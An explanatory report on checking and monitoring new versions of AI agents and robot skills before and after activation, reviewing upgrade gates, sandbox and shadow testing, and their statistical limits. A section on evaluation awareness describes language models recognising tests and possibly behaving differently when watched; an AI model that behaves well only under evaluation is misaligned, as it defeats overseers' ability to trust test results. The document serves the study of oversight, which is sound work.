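The same work provides some evidence that pass/fail checks can miss a change in behaviour. Bhardwaj compared these checks with "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise each run in a few numbers based on features such as the pattern of tool use. The fingerprints had an 86% chance of detecting a change where pass/fail testing had none. As with MI9, though, a changed fingerprint does not show whether the new behaviour is unsafe.

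### Why upgrade checks cannot replace execution-time checks

Upgrade checks also have limits. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if a rule depends on what an agent did earlier in a task, an operator can enforce it only at run time. The agent chooses its steps as it goes, and two runs of the same task may differ.

Three of the eight sample rules depend only on the agent and its registration, so an operator can check them before a task starts. These three require an unaltered definition, complete documentation and permitted working hours. The other five depend on events during the task, such as whether a person has approved an external message or how many steps the agent has taken.

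One of the five involves two agents at a financial institution. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal must not then delegate work to the trading agent. Each agent may be acting within its own permissions even when the delegation breaks this rule, so testing a new version of either one can't show whether a violation will happen on a particular day.

Tests before activation can estimate how often a new version will break such a rule, but they can't stop a run that breaks it. Version admission could guarantee compliance by refusing permissions, for example by rejecting every office agent that can both read the customer database and send email. That would prevent the leak described earlier, but it would also exclude agents that use both permissions properly.

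Kaptein and colleagues also concede the main argument for upgrade checks, which is that fixed rules applied step by step may miss a gradual shift in behaviour if each step stays below the threshold for intervention, and that detecting the shift requires a baseline. Their design stores a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition. If someone revises a prompt or adds a tool, the hash changes and the agent must register again and pass the checks that depend only on its definition and records. However, the design does not compare the agent's behaviour with that of the previous version.

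A change made by an outside supplier may not even alter the hash. In an illustrative example from *AgentAssay*, a customer-support agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday. The model's provider then updates the model without notice, and by Wednesday accuracy has fallen to 71%. If the agent's definition gives only the model's name, the definition will be identical on both days. As with the renamed calendar field, only controls on the running agent can limit the damage.

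## What is checked before a new version may be activated?

In the pipeline that Qin and colleagues propose, the upgrade manager first records both versions so that they can be compared, then examines the candidate in four ways.

### Registration

The upgrade manager enters each candidate in a registry that holds every version of the same capability module. The entry gives the module's name, the version number and the parent version. It also lists the permissions the candidate requests, the settings in which it may run and a hash of the interface manifest. Later stages add their test results and every activation and rollback.

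The agent can choose only from the registry's list of active versions. The registry also keeps older versions for rollback.

Each candidate has a state, such as registered, sandboxed, active or rejected. The upgrade manager changes the state based on check results and evidence from runs.

### The interface check

The interface check compares the candidate's manifest with the active version's, and most of it needs no trial run. It covers the inputs and outputs, the call format, the conditions that must hold before and after a call, and the other software the module needs. The candidate is compatible if the agent's planner can call it as before, conditionally compatible if a small adaptation is enough, and incompatible if someone would have to change the planner or the runtime.

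A compatible interface is weak evidence that a new version is safe. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a program that lets an agent run commands on a computer. One release added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule about permitted commands, written for one shell, no longer controlled what could run because the agent could now choose another.

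Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They found 580 changes to a tool's inputs that left every old call valid. In 412 of these, the new version gave the agent more freedom in at least one input. The researchers judged that at least 76 gave the agent control over something that matters for security, such as where data goes or how a command runs. A few servers accounted for most of these cases, so the rate elsewhere could be very different.

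They also surveyed eight products that connect agents to such tools or scan the tools for risks. They found none that asks the user to reapprove a tool when its inputs widen, but could not determine what two of the products do.

### The policy check

Catching a change like the new shell argument is the job of the policy check, which compares the candidate's permissions with the current rules and the deployment profile. Its main quantity is policy coverage:

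coverage = (ways the module can run that the rules constrain) / (all the ways it can run)

After the update that lets the household assistant set up standing orders, its payment module might be able to move money in six ways, of which the rules cover five. Coverage would then be 5/6, or 0.83. A candidate version passes only if coverage is above a threshold and every high-risk mode of operation has a rule. The second condition is needed because the coverage fraction counts a harmless mode the same as an unlimited transfer.

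Someone still has to list the ways the module can run. If nobody thought of standing orders, they would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage would be 1.00.

### The behavioural check

A candidate can have a familiar interface and full policy coverage and still behave worse, as the new gripper did. Qin and colleagues therefore summarise the runs of each version in a behavioural signature of six averages:

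B = (success rate, running time, retries, rule violations, anomalies, recoveries triggered)

The check calculates a distance d(B_old, B_new) between the two signatures. Qin and colleagues don't specify d, so it is unclear how to weigh a second of delay against one more anomaly per hundred runs. The distance also increases when a module improves, so they add a rule about the direction of change, under which a candidate is suspicious if its success rate rises while its safety figures get sharply worse.

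The gripper's anomaly rate rose by 0.13, far more than the detection threshold of a 0.05 increase. Another faulty candidate raised the rate by only 0.04 and passed. A series of such upgrades could do much more damage, because the check compares each candidate only with the version in service. Four upgrades that each added 0.04 would take the anomaly rate from 0.05 to 0.21 without any single increase crossing the threshold. An operator could prevent this by also comparing each candidate with an older version from the registry.

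Ameur and colleagues avoid the problem in their rule for tool updates. Under this rule, the user's approval carries over only if the new version gives the agent no freedom that it lacked under the old one. They proved that if every update meets this condition, no series of updates can widen the authority that the user originally approved, which a tolerance of "at most 0.05 worse" does not guarantee.

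Qin and colleagues concede that six averages can miss rare events and faults that depend on the order of steps. The check also needs runs to summarise, so it can't finish until the candidate has run in the sandbox or in shadow mode, although the pipeline lists the check in the stage before those.

The remaining check, recovery compatibility, determines whether the system could still return to the old version, switch to another method or stop safely if the new version failed.

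### Combining the four results

An aggregation procedure turns the results into a recommendation. It works down seven lines and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the interface is incompatible, reject the candidate.
2. If the policy result is incompatible, reject it.
3. If the policy result calls for review, send it to a person.
4. If the behaviour is incompatible, confine it to the sandbox.
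5. If recovery is incompatible, confine it to the sandbox or send it to a person.
6. If the behaviour is only conditionally acceptable or recovery is fragile, let it run in shadow.
7. Otherwise, recommend activation.

Because of this order, a good result on another check can't make up for an incompatible interface. For example, a grasping module that succeeds every time is useless if the planner can't call it.

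However, no line of the procedure handles the result "conditionally compatible", which both the interface and policy checks can return. If nothing else is wrong, a candidate with that result reaches line 7 with no conditions attached. Elsewhere in the paper, Qin and colleagues intend such candidates to be restricted, for example by limiting them to simulation or requiring human approval. Code that followed the seven lines literally would omit those restrictions.

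The paper also gives two different rules for fragile recovery. Under line 6, the candidate runs in shadow, where it controls nothing. The main text allows it to be activated as long as a rollback is ready, which would let it move the robot.

### The activation gate

A candidate recommended for activation must still pass the activation gate, which uses the recommendation together with the sandbox results, the differences that appeared in shadow testing, and the deployment profile. The gate applies fixed rules and thresholds so that a person can trace why a candidate passed.

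The deployment profile can change the outcome for the same candidate. The real-robot profile allows fewer anomalies and retries than the simulation profile, and favours activation with a rollback ready. In a workspace shared with people, the upgrade manager also sends candidates back for review more readily. A module that moves faster than its predecessor might therefore be activated immediately in simulation, activated on a real robot only with a rollback ready, and not activated in the shared workspace.

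Qin and colleagues describe these profiles in words but give no separate cut-offs for them, so an operator copying the design would have to choose the numbers.

### How the planted candidates scored

For the screening experiment, Qin and colleagues gave every candidate a score from 0 to 1 on each check, plus a composite. They published the scores for one random seed:

| Kind of candidate | Interface | Policy | Behaviour | Recovery | Composite | Decision |
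|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (6 designs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997–0.999 | Accepted |
| Interface drift (2) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.78–0.79 | 1.00 | 0.824–0.826 | Rejected |
| Policy expansion (2) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.957 | Rejected |
| Behavioural regression (2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78–0.80 | 1.00 | 0.936–0.940 | Rejected |
| Marginal (2) | 1.00 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.97 | 0.961–0.963 | Accepted |

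One benign candidate is a plain improvement. It scores 1.00 on all four checks and 0.999 overall, so it passes under any sensible rule.

A policy-expansion candidate requests more access than the rules cover, such as direct control of the motors. It scores 0.83 on policy and gets full marks on everything else. The upgrade manager rejects it because its policy score is below the cut-off, even though its composite score is 0.957.

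One marginal candidate is slightly worse in three respects, scoring 0.97 on policy, 0.93 on behaviour and 0.97 on recovery. No score is low enough to fail, and the upgrade manager accepts the candidate with a composite of 0.963. A later stage then has to catch the fault.

The checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 benign ones. The six faulty candidates they accepted were the marginal ones.

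The composite score is puzzling because Qin and colleagues argue against reducing compatibility to a single number, and they give no formula for the score. In the policy-expansion row, a shortfall of 0.17 on policy lowers the composite by 0.043, which implies a weight of about 0.25. The behavioural rows imply a weight of about 0.30. The composite therefore looks like a weighted average, in which full marks on three checks can largely offset a failure on the fourth. For example, the policy-expansion candidate scores only 0.006 below the marginal one.

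All the decisions in the table fit either a single cut-off of 0.96 on the composite or separate cut-offs on the four checks, so the scores alone can't show which rule was used. The seven-line procedure fits less well, because it would have sent the behavioural regressions to the sandbox instead of rejecting them.

The results section lists the separate cut-offs as 0.85 for policy and 0.90 for behaviour, but the appendix reverses the two values. The reversal may be a mistake, and it changes none of the decisions above.

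The screening result is limited evidence because the 42 candidates were easy to separate. The benign ones all have composite scores of at least 0.997 and the faulty ones have at most 0.963, so any cut-off between those figures would have sorted them all correctly. The benign candidates also barely differ from the versions they replace, whereas a real improvement usually changes how a module behaves, which would lower its behavioural score.

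The scores are also identical for grasping, aligning and placing, and the share of faulty candidates blocked did not vary between seeds. Trials of three different skills would be unlikely to produce such uniform results, so the behavioural scores probably reflect how the researchers set the faults more than what the arm did.

### Moving the thresholds

Qin and colleagues repeated the screening with all four cut-offs 10% lower and then 10% higher. The checks blocked 37.5% of the faulty candidates at the lower setting, 75% at the original one and 100% at the higher one. No setting led to an unsafe activation, which they take as a sign that the pipeline is robust. But when the checks blocked only 37.5%, the later stages must have prevented the harm. The checks themselves are quite sensitive to a small change in the cut-offs.

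The 37.5% figure, or three designs out of eight, is also hard to reproduce from the published scores. Lowering the appendix's cut-offs by 10% gives a policy threshold of 0.81 and a behavioural threshold of 0.765. The policy-expansion candidates (0.83) and the behavioural regressions (0.78 and 0.80) would then pass, and only the two interface designs (25%) would be blocked. With the cut-offs from the results section, four designs (50%) would fail.

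The higher setting raises the interface cut-off from 0.95 to 1.045. No candidate can score above 1, so this cut-off would reject every candidate. Qin and colleagues report that no benign candidate was rejected, so their software presumably capped the cut-off at 1.

### The same candidates under three profiles

In an experiment with three deployment profiles, the pipeline intercepted every faulty candidate under each profile. Task success was 77.3% for simulation, 75.7% for the real robot and 75.4% for the shared workspace. These differences are no larger than the variation between seeds.

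The "false accept rate" was 54.4%, 58.9% and 64.4% respectively. Qin and colleagues define this as the share of faulty candidates that the system wrongly activates. By that definition, the pipeline would have activated more than half of the faulty candidates while also intercepting all of them, which makes little sense. Qin and colleagues explain the figures by saying that stricter profiles reject more candidates, including some benign ones.

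The arithmetic supports reading the rate as the share of benign candidates rejected. Five seeds with 18 benign candidates each make 90, and the three percentages match 49, 53 and 58 out of 90 exactly. No whole number of the 120 faulty candidates gives any of these percentages. The same confusion appears in the screening experiment, where Qin and colleagues report a false accept rate of 0% because no benign candidate was rejected. By their own definition, the rate there would be 25%.

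If this reading is right, even the relaxed simulation profile refused 49 of 90 good upgrades, which makes the result much less favourable than it first appears. The later stages or the gate probably refused them, since the compatibility checks had accepted every benign candidate in the screening experiment. The stricter profiles refused a few more, so the choice of profile does change decisions. But the experiment can't show that stricter profiles make an upgrade safer, because the relaxed one had already intercepted every faulty candidate.

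### Upgrades without a manifest

The interface and policy checks depend on a manifest, which many upgrades don't have. Neither a new model checkpoint (a saved set of a model's parameters) nor a reworded prompt comes with a list of what the model may do. Qin and colleagues raise this problem for robots in which one learned model, such as Google's RT-2, does everything, leaving no separate modules to compare. They regard it as the strongest objection to their architecture.

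They reply that even a single model goes through versions, and someone has to accept or refuse each new checkpoint. They add that most industrial robots still use separately validated modules, and that many newer designs combine a large model with specialised modules, so both kinds of upgrade occur.

This shows that the decision remains, but not that the four checks would help with it. Qin and colleagues' interface check would compare the inputs and possible actions of the old and new checkpoints. Two checkpoints of one model usually share both, so the new one would pass without the operator learning anything. The policy check would need a list of everything the new model might do, which nobody can write. The operator would have to rely mostly on the behavioural check, and the experiments did not include a checkpoint.

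In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues tested a gate that judged retrained skills only by their performance in simulated trials. The gate rejected all twelve regressions they had planted, a result they say its calibration nearly guaranteed. It also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that had nothing wrong with them.

The operator of a software agent can check more by writing a manifest for the whole agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) treats the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and skills as what a user authorises. It separates competence (what the agent can plan), affordance (what actions its tools make available) and authority (what effects the surrounding system permits). A new checkpoint mainly changes competence, which no manifest can capture, but an operator can list the agent's tools and permissions and compare the lists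 before and after an upgrade.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, designed a record for checking a new version of an agent before it is activated. The record lists the agent's model, tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approval rules and logging, and includes a hash of the prompt. A program compares one version of the record with the next. They wrote records for 13 open-source agents and deliberately introduced 33 changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or disabling logging. The program detected all 33 and classified each correctly.

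The changes were edits to the records themselves, so the test shows that the program can find a difference between two files, but not that a record matches the agent it describes. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

Ge and colleagues call this kind of comparison authority-change review. They note that it informs reviewers' release decisions, but that enforcing those decisions and checking that the running agent complies are separate tasks. The review therefore covers part of the policy check, but no activation gate enforces its result.

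Permissions outside the prompt can limit the damage from a bad prompt update if the runtime enforces them. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), which tests instruction updates for a personal agent, includes a case where the runtime did not. The agent had read-only access, but when it tried to write a draft, the runtime sent the request to a simulated service without checking it locally. The service rejected the request, so nothing was written.

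## What do sandbox evaluation and shadow deployment each find?

A quarter of the faulty candidates passed the compatibility checks in the screening experiment, so later stages had to catch them. The next two stages run the candidate to look for the remaining faults. In a sandbox, it works alone on tasks the operator has chosen, while in a shadow deployment it receives the same live inputs as the active version but controls nothing.

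### Three ways to run a candidate in isolation

Qin and colleagues built a sandbox with three modes. The first uses normal tasks to measure ordinary performance, such as how often a grasping module picks up an object. The second injects disturbances such as sensor noise, delays or a failed tool. The third stress-tests permissions with tasks that might lead the candidate to behave unsafely or make calls it has no right to make. For example, a test could give the household assistant a bill that is easiest to pay by setting up a standing order nobody asked for.

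From the records of these runs, the upgrade manager computes the same measures as in the behavioural signature, except for running time.

Version 1.3 of the gripper would look good if it were tested only on normal tasks. To expose its damaged recovery, the operator has to make some grasps fail, which the second mode can do, and then check whether the rollback procedure still works from where the failure left the arm.

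### What an average hides

A candidate version can have a higher success rate than the old version and still fail tasks that the old one handled. In *AgentDevel*, Zhang (2026) therefore compares two versions of a software agent case by case. A case that the old version passed and the new one fails counts as a regression, and the reverse counts as a fix.

Here is an invented example for a customer-service agent:

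| Test case | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Pass | Pass | None |
| Refund a faulty item | Pass | Pass | None |
| Refuse a refund after the deadline | Pass | Fail | Regression |
| Change a delivery address | Fail | Pass | Fix |
| Apply a discount code | Fail | Pass | Fix |
| Reply in the customer's language | Fail | Pass | Fix |

The new version passes five cases and the old one passes three, so the new version has the higher average. However, it fails one case that the old version passed, and that case tests a safeguard.

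Zhang divides the number of regressions by the number of cases the old version passed, since a case that already failed can't regress. In the example, the regression rate is 1/3.

AgentDevel uses this comparison to decide whether to release a revised agent. It runs the current agent on development cases, and a separate language model describes the failures without seeing the agent's prompt or code. Scripts then group the failures, and a coding agent proposes one revised version. The gate weighs that version's fixes against its regressions and checks whether the fixes are the kind intended. Zhang leaves the thresholds to each team.

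On StableToolBench, a benchmark for tool use, the third candidate fixed 42 cases and broke 28. A gate based on the average would have accepted it for its net gain of 14, but AgentDevel rejected it because it broke 4% of the cases that had worked. AgentDevel accepted the first candidate, which fixed 38 cases and broke only 4. It accepted eight of the eleven candidates, and none of those eight broke more than 0.7% of the working cases.

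Zhang also ran the process without the gate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out tasks | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| Fixes | 214 | 230 |
| Regressions | 18 | 95 |
| Regression rate | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 |

The bad-release result is weak evidence because Zhang defines a bad release as one whose regressions exceed a set threshold, and a gate that rejects candidates with many regressions will almost inevitably do well on that measure. The scores are more informative because the agent scored slightly higher without the gate but had about five times as many regressions, so a team tracking only the score would have had no reason to prefer the gate.

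Small edits to a prompt can cause regressions too. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested several prompt changes on two small open models. Stricter output format instructions helped both models extract data. But when Commey added generic rules to the prompt, one model's score fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answering from sources and citing them. A team that tested only data extraction would have missed such a drop.

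A case can also change from pass to fail by chance. If an agent passes a case 90% of the time, each pass has a 10% chance of being followed by a failure on the next run, even if the agent hasn't changed. With 700 such passes, that would produce about 70 false regressions. StableToolBench had roughly 700 passing cases, and the accepted candidates showed only two to five regressions each, so chance changes must have been rare there. They are likely to be more common in live agents, and *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that teams must separate true regressions from this normal variation. One way is to run each case several times with both versions, which multiplies the cost.

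### A gate that can promote, hold or reject

A study from March 2026 tested a gate that looks at five measures separately. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, applied it to a marketing assistant made up of eight agents, which was still in internal use. Each new build had to answer a bank of test questions, and the gate compared the results with fixed thresholds:

- The build completes at least 80% of the tasks.
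- It keeps track of the context in at least 90% of research conversations.
- It answers 95% of questions within 15 seconds.
- It passes at least 95% of the safety tests.
- It cites a source in at least 80% of the answers that need one.

The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds. If any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, the result is "rollback", which here means rejecting the build before release rather than restoring an earlier version. Anything in between is a "hold", and an engineer decides. The citation threshold is 80%, so the gate rejects a build that scores below 56% on citations.

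The published pseudocode treats a higher value as better for every measure. Taken literally, it would reject any build that answered in under 10.5 seconds. The real gate promoted several builds that fast, so it must have handled response time differently.

Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two. Both rejected builds had completed 100% of their tasks but cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them. Without the citation measure, the gate would have promoted both. This supports using separate measures, but the evidence is limited to two failures, which occurred in the first two runs on the same measure and may have had the same cause.

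The gate also does not compare a build with its predecessor. Citation coverage was 100% in run 33 and 86% in run 35, and the gate promoted both builds. The test questions had changed between the two runs, so the drop may not have been a regression. To find out, Maiorano would have had to run both builds on the same questions, as AgentDevel does.

Maiorano asked two people to judge 60 answers without knowing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of the answers, which is poor, since the gate had passed 40 of the 60 and accepting every answer would also have given 67% agreement. Agreement was low partly because 16 of the 20 failures were for slow responses, which a reader can't see in the text. But a language model that also judged the answers rejected nine of the 40 that the gate had passed, for reasons that included incomplete answers and invented product features.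 The gate can check whether an answer cites a source, but not whether the source supports it.

### How much 150 clean runs prove

Suppose a candidate completes 150 sandbox runs without a single unsafe action. This is a realistic number, since Qin and colleagues planned 150 tasks per seed for each condition. If the true probability of an unsafe action in one run is p, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in 150 runs is:

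(1 − p)^150

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of 150 clean runs is 22%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. The chance falls to 4.8% if the failure rate is 2%, and to only 1% if it is 3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 150 clean runs therefore can't rule out a true failure rate of about 2%. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day would make about 20 unsafe ones.

The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs, so an operator would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring it down to 0.1%. Commey recommends a core set of 50 to 200 cases that a team can rerun after every change. A perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% on 50 cases and 1.5% on 200. Sets of this size can find common regressions but can't rule out rare ones.

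Injected disturbances can reveal a rare fault sooner because they make failures more frequent, so the failure rate under disturbance doesn't estimate the rate in service. Even the limit from undisturbed runs holds only if the sandbox tasks resemble the real ones.

### Running beside the active version

Shadow deployment tests the candidate on inputs that the operator did not choose. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after tests in a simulator and on recorded data, and before a canary release. Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026) recommends it for products such as clinical research platforms.

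In the robot pipeline, the upgrade manager records three kinds of divergence between the versions:

- Output divergence means that the versions propose different actions. For example, version 1.2 of the gripper would use 12 newtons and version 1.3 would use 16.8.
- Governance-signal divergence means that one version triggers a rule or an anomaly alarm and the other does not.
- Trace-envelope divergence appears to mean that the run as a whole departs from the expected pattern, for instance through more retries. Qin and colleagues name this kind but don't define it.

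When the candidate's output differs from the active version's, the candidate's may be better or worse, so someone has to decide which version was right. For example, the log shows a divergence if the active version sends a customer's complaint to the wrong department and the candidate would have sent it to the right one. Governance signals are easier to interpret because the rules supply a standard, but these signals reveal only faults that the rules cover.

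### What each stage detected in the experiment

Qin and colleagues compared the two stages by counting how many problems each one detected. These are the averages per random seed:

| Kind of problem | Detected in the sandbox | Added by shadow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drift (behaviour closer to or beyond the rules) | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls that end in a timeout | 18 | About 7 |
| Degraded recovery | 6 | 0 |
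| Unstable retries | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 48 (60%) | About 32 (40%) |

Qin and colleagues do not state how many stalls shadow deployment added, but the other figures imply 7. If 48 detections are 60% of the total, the total is 80, which leaves 32 for shadow deployment, including the 7 stalls.

The abstract describes 40% of upgrade regressions as invisible to the sandbox, but that figure is a share of detections, not of faulty candidates. Each seed had 24 faulty candidates and about 80 detections, so many candidates must have been counted more than once. All 32 shadow detections could in principle concern candidates that the sandbox had already flagged.

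Qin and colleagues say that some candidates looked acceptable in the sandbox and then diverged in shadow mode, but they don't say how many. They also define a measure for the share of regressions after activation that were already visible in shadow mode, but they report no value for it.

The counts don't show how many detections were false alarms either. In the experiment with three deployment profiles, the pipeline seems to have refused more than half of the benign candidates. If the sandbox or shadow stage caused those refusals, some of the 80 detections may be false alarms.

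The "live" inputs were also simulated. Qin and colleagues attribute the unstable retries to live timing, which the sandbox did not reproduce. But the sandbox can inject delays, so the fact that it found no cases probably reflects how the researchers set the timing in each simulation. An operator who copied realistic timing into the sandbox might find the same retries.

Qin and colleagues also don't specify whether the detection counts came from a fast simulation or a physics simulation, so it's unclear how much physics the comparison involved. They report overhead for both, with all the stages before activation taking about 7 milliseconds per candidate in the fast simulation and 2 to 5 seconds in the physics simulation. They acknowledge that not testing on a real robot is a notable gap, since shadow deployment is supposed to catch differences between tests and real conditions.

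The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that two tests with different inputs and timing find partly different faults. The 60:40 split should not be expected to hold for other systems.

### When a model recognises the test

Real deployments differ from sandboxes in ways that are hard to reproduce. For software agents, *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* mentions prompts that grow with every turn, agents that start other agents, and pauses while tools run. It concludes that no recording fully matches live traffic. The traffic also changes, so a version that passed on earlier traffic may fail later.

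Language models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked which kind each one was.

Li and colleagues score the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

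Earlier work found similar results. Li and colleagues say that Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 on agent transcripts. These studies measure what a model can do when asked, so they do not show that it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Some models say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

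The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. A March 2026 post by OpenAI on work with the evaluation group Apollo Research states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

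This matters for upgrades because the old and new versions may not recognise tests equally well. In Li and colleagues' results, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest score in its family. If a newer model breaks fewer rules in the sandbox than the one it replaces, it may be safer, or it may be behaving well because it is better at detecting the sandbox. Comparing the versions on the same cases can't distinguish between these explanations.

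The concern is smaller for a narrow robot skill such as grasping, which has no language model to reason about its situation. Such a skill can still perform differently on simulated images than on real ones, but that is an ordinary mismatch between test and use.

### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder to recognise as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. The new model receives the earlier part of a real conversation and writes the next reply. OpenAI then checks the replies for misbehaviour and estimates how common each kind will be after release. The method resembles a shadow deployment on recorded inputs, since no user receives the new replies.

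OpenAI compared the simulation's predictions with what happened after release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases.

The simulation was less useful for small changes. OpenAI compared it with a simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. An operator can therefore use such a simulation to look for large regressions, but small predicted differences are weak evidence of a real change.

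A replay of real traffic can also miss rare dangers. If a misbehaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a replay of 10,000 will probably not include it. OpenAI therefore recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks, and deployment simulation for the range of more common problems. Targeted tests may be easier to recognise as tests, so neither method replaces the other.

Another weakness of replayed conversations is that an older model wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so the new model has to continue a conversation it might have steered differently. OpenAI measures this error by having one model continue both an older model's conversations and its own, then comparing how often it misbehaves in each.

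Li and colleagues found that such traces persist. The models they tested rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages in each conversation. How much a test made from real conversations looks like a test may therefore depend on which model took part in them.

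### The consequences that a shadow agent never sees

Live shadow deployments of agents that work in several steps have the same weakness. Suppose a customer with two recent orders asks for a refund. The active version assumes the customer means the latest order and asks what was wrong with it. The candidate would have asked which order the customer meant. But the customer sees only the active version's question and replies, "The screen was cracked." The candidate receives an answer to a question it didn't ask, and nobody learns whether its own question would have worked better.

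The comparison is fair until the first step at which the versions differ. After that, the candidate is working in a situation that the active version created. If the versions have a 95% chance of agreeing at each step, and the steps are independent, they will agree on all of the first ten steps in about 60% of tasks and on all of the first twenty in about 36%. The comparison therefore covers the beginning of a long task much better than the end.

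An operator can deal with this by putting the candidate back on the active version's path after every step. That shows what the candidate would do next in each situation the active version reaches, but it doesn't test the situations that only the candidate would reach, such as the aftermath of its own mistakes.

The alternative is to let the candidate continue on its own path, with something in place of the real consequences:

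| Substitute | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Real tools with read-only access | The candidate can look up different records from the active version and get true answers | It can't change anything, so the effects of its changes remain unknown |
| A stub, which returns a prepared response | The candidate can go on after a blocked action such as a payment | The response may be wrong, and later look-ups may contradict it |
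| A replay of recorded responses | The responses are real, including delays and errors | It has no response for a call that the active version never made |
| A simulator | It can respond to any action and keep track of the effects | Its responses are only as good as its model of the tools, objects or people |

Stubs can hide the fault that the operator is looking for. For example, the customer-service agent refunds some customers twice when it retries. If the stub always reports success, the agent never has a reason to retry, and the shadow log shows no problem. The operator would need a stub that sometimes reports an error after the payment has gone through, which someone can write only if they have already thought of that failure.

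A stub also needs to store the changes it reports. If it reports that an address has been changed but the next look-up returns the old address from the real database, the candidate may try again or tell the customer that something is wrong. The log would then show a fault that the stub caused. A temporary copy of the affected records can prevent this by letting the candidate read back its own changes, but it can't show how a customer, a bank or another agent would have reacted to them.

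Qin and colleagues found that only shadow deployment detected unstable retries. It may have been able to detect them because a robot's shadow version runs in a simulator. A module retries after it has failed, so the candidate must have received feedback about its simulated failures. If a software agent's shadow calls have no effect and return no errors, its shadow log may contain no retries to count. The finding may therefore not apply to such an agent, and the sandbox, with its deliberately broken tools, could be a better place to look for unstable retries.

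## How does online monitoring detect a regression after activation?

In the pipeline that Qin and colleagues propose, the upgrade manager keeps collecting evidence about a new version after activation and can still withdraw it. It does so because the earlier tests cover a limited number of runs, and real work may involve different objects, slower sensors or longer tasks.

### What the upgrade monitor tracks

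The upgrade monitor tracks a version's recent success rate, policy warnings, anomalies and human interventions over many episodes, where an episode is one complete use of a module, such as a single grasp. From these it chooses one of four outputs. Here is how they might apply to a new version of a customer-service agent:

| Output | Effect | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The new version stays active | Complaints about refunds stay at their old level |
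| Restrict | The new version works only in lower-risk settings | It makes mistakes only on large refunds, so it may now handle only small ones |
| Escalate | A person decides | Staff overrule the agent more often, but nobody knows why |
| Roll back | The previous version becomes active again | Duplicate refunds have tripled |

Qin and colleagues make these decisions depend on thresholds, but they don't give the thresholds or explain which patterns lead to which output.

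The upgrade monitor can detect that bad grasps have become more common, whereas the runtime watcher judges one episode at a time. To detect this, the monitor needs the old version's record, but the formula Qin and colleagues give for it includes only the new version's data, the rules and the context. The monitor therefore compares the two versions only if someone uses the old record to set the thresholds.

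### How many episodes it takes

Suppose an operator knows that the old version had anomalies in 5% of episodes, and wants to notice if the new one has them in 18%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The approximate number of episodes is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the new one, while 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the two error rates. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.18, the result is about 28 episodes. The operator could raise an alarm if four or more of the 28 episodes are anomalous. By exact calculation, this rule has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 77% chance of detecting the rise.

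If the operator doesn't know the old rate and has to measure both versions side by side, each version needs more episodes:

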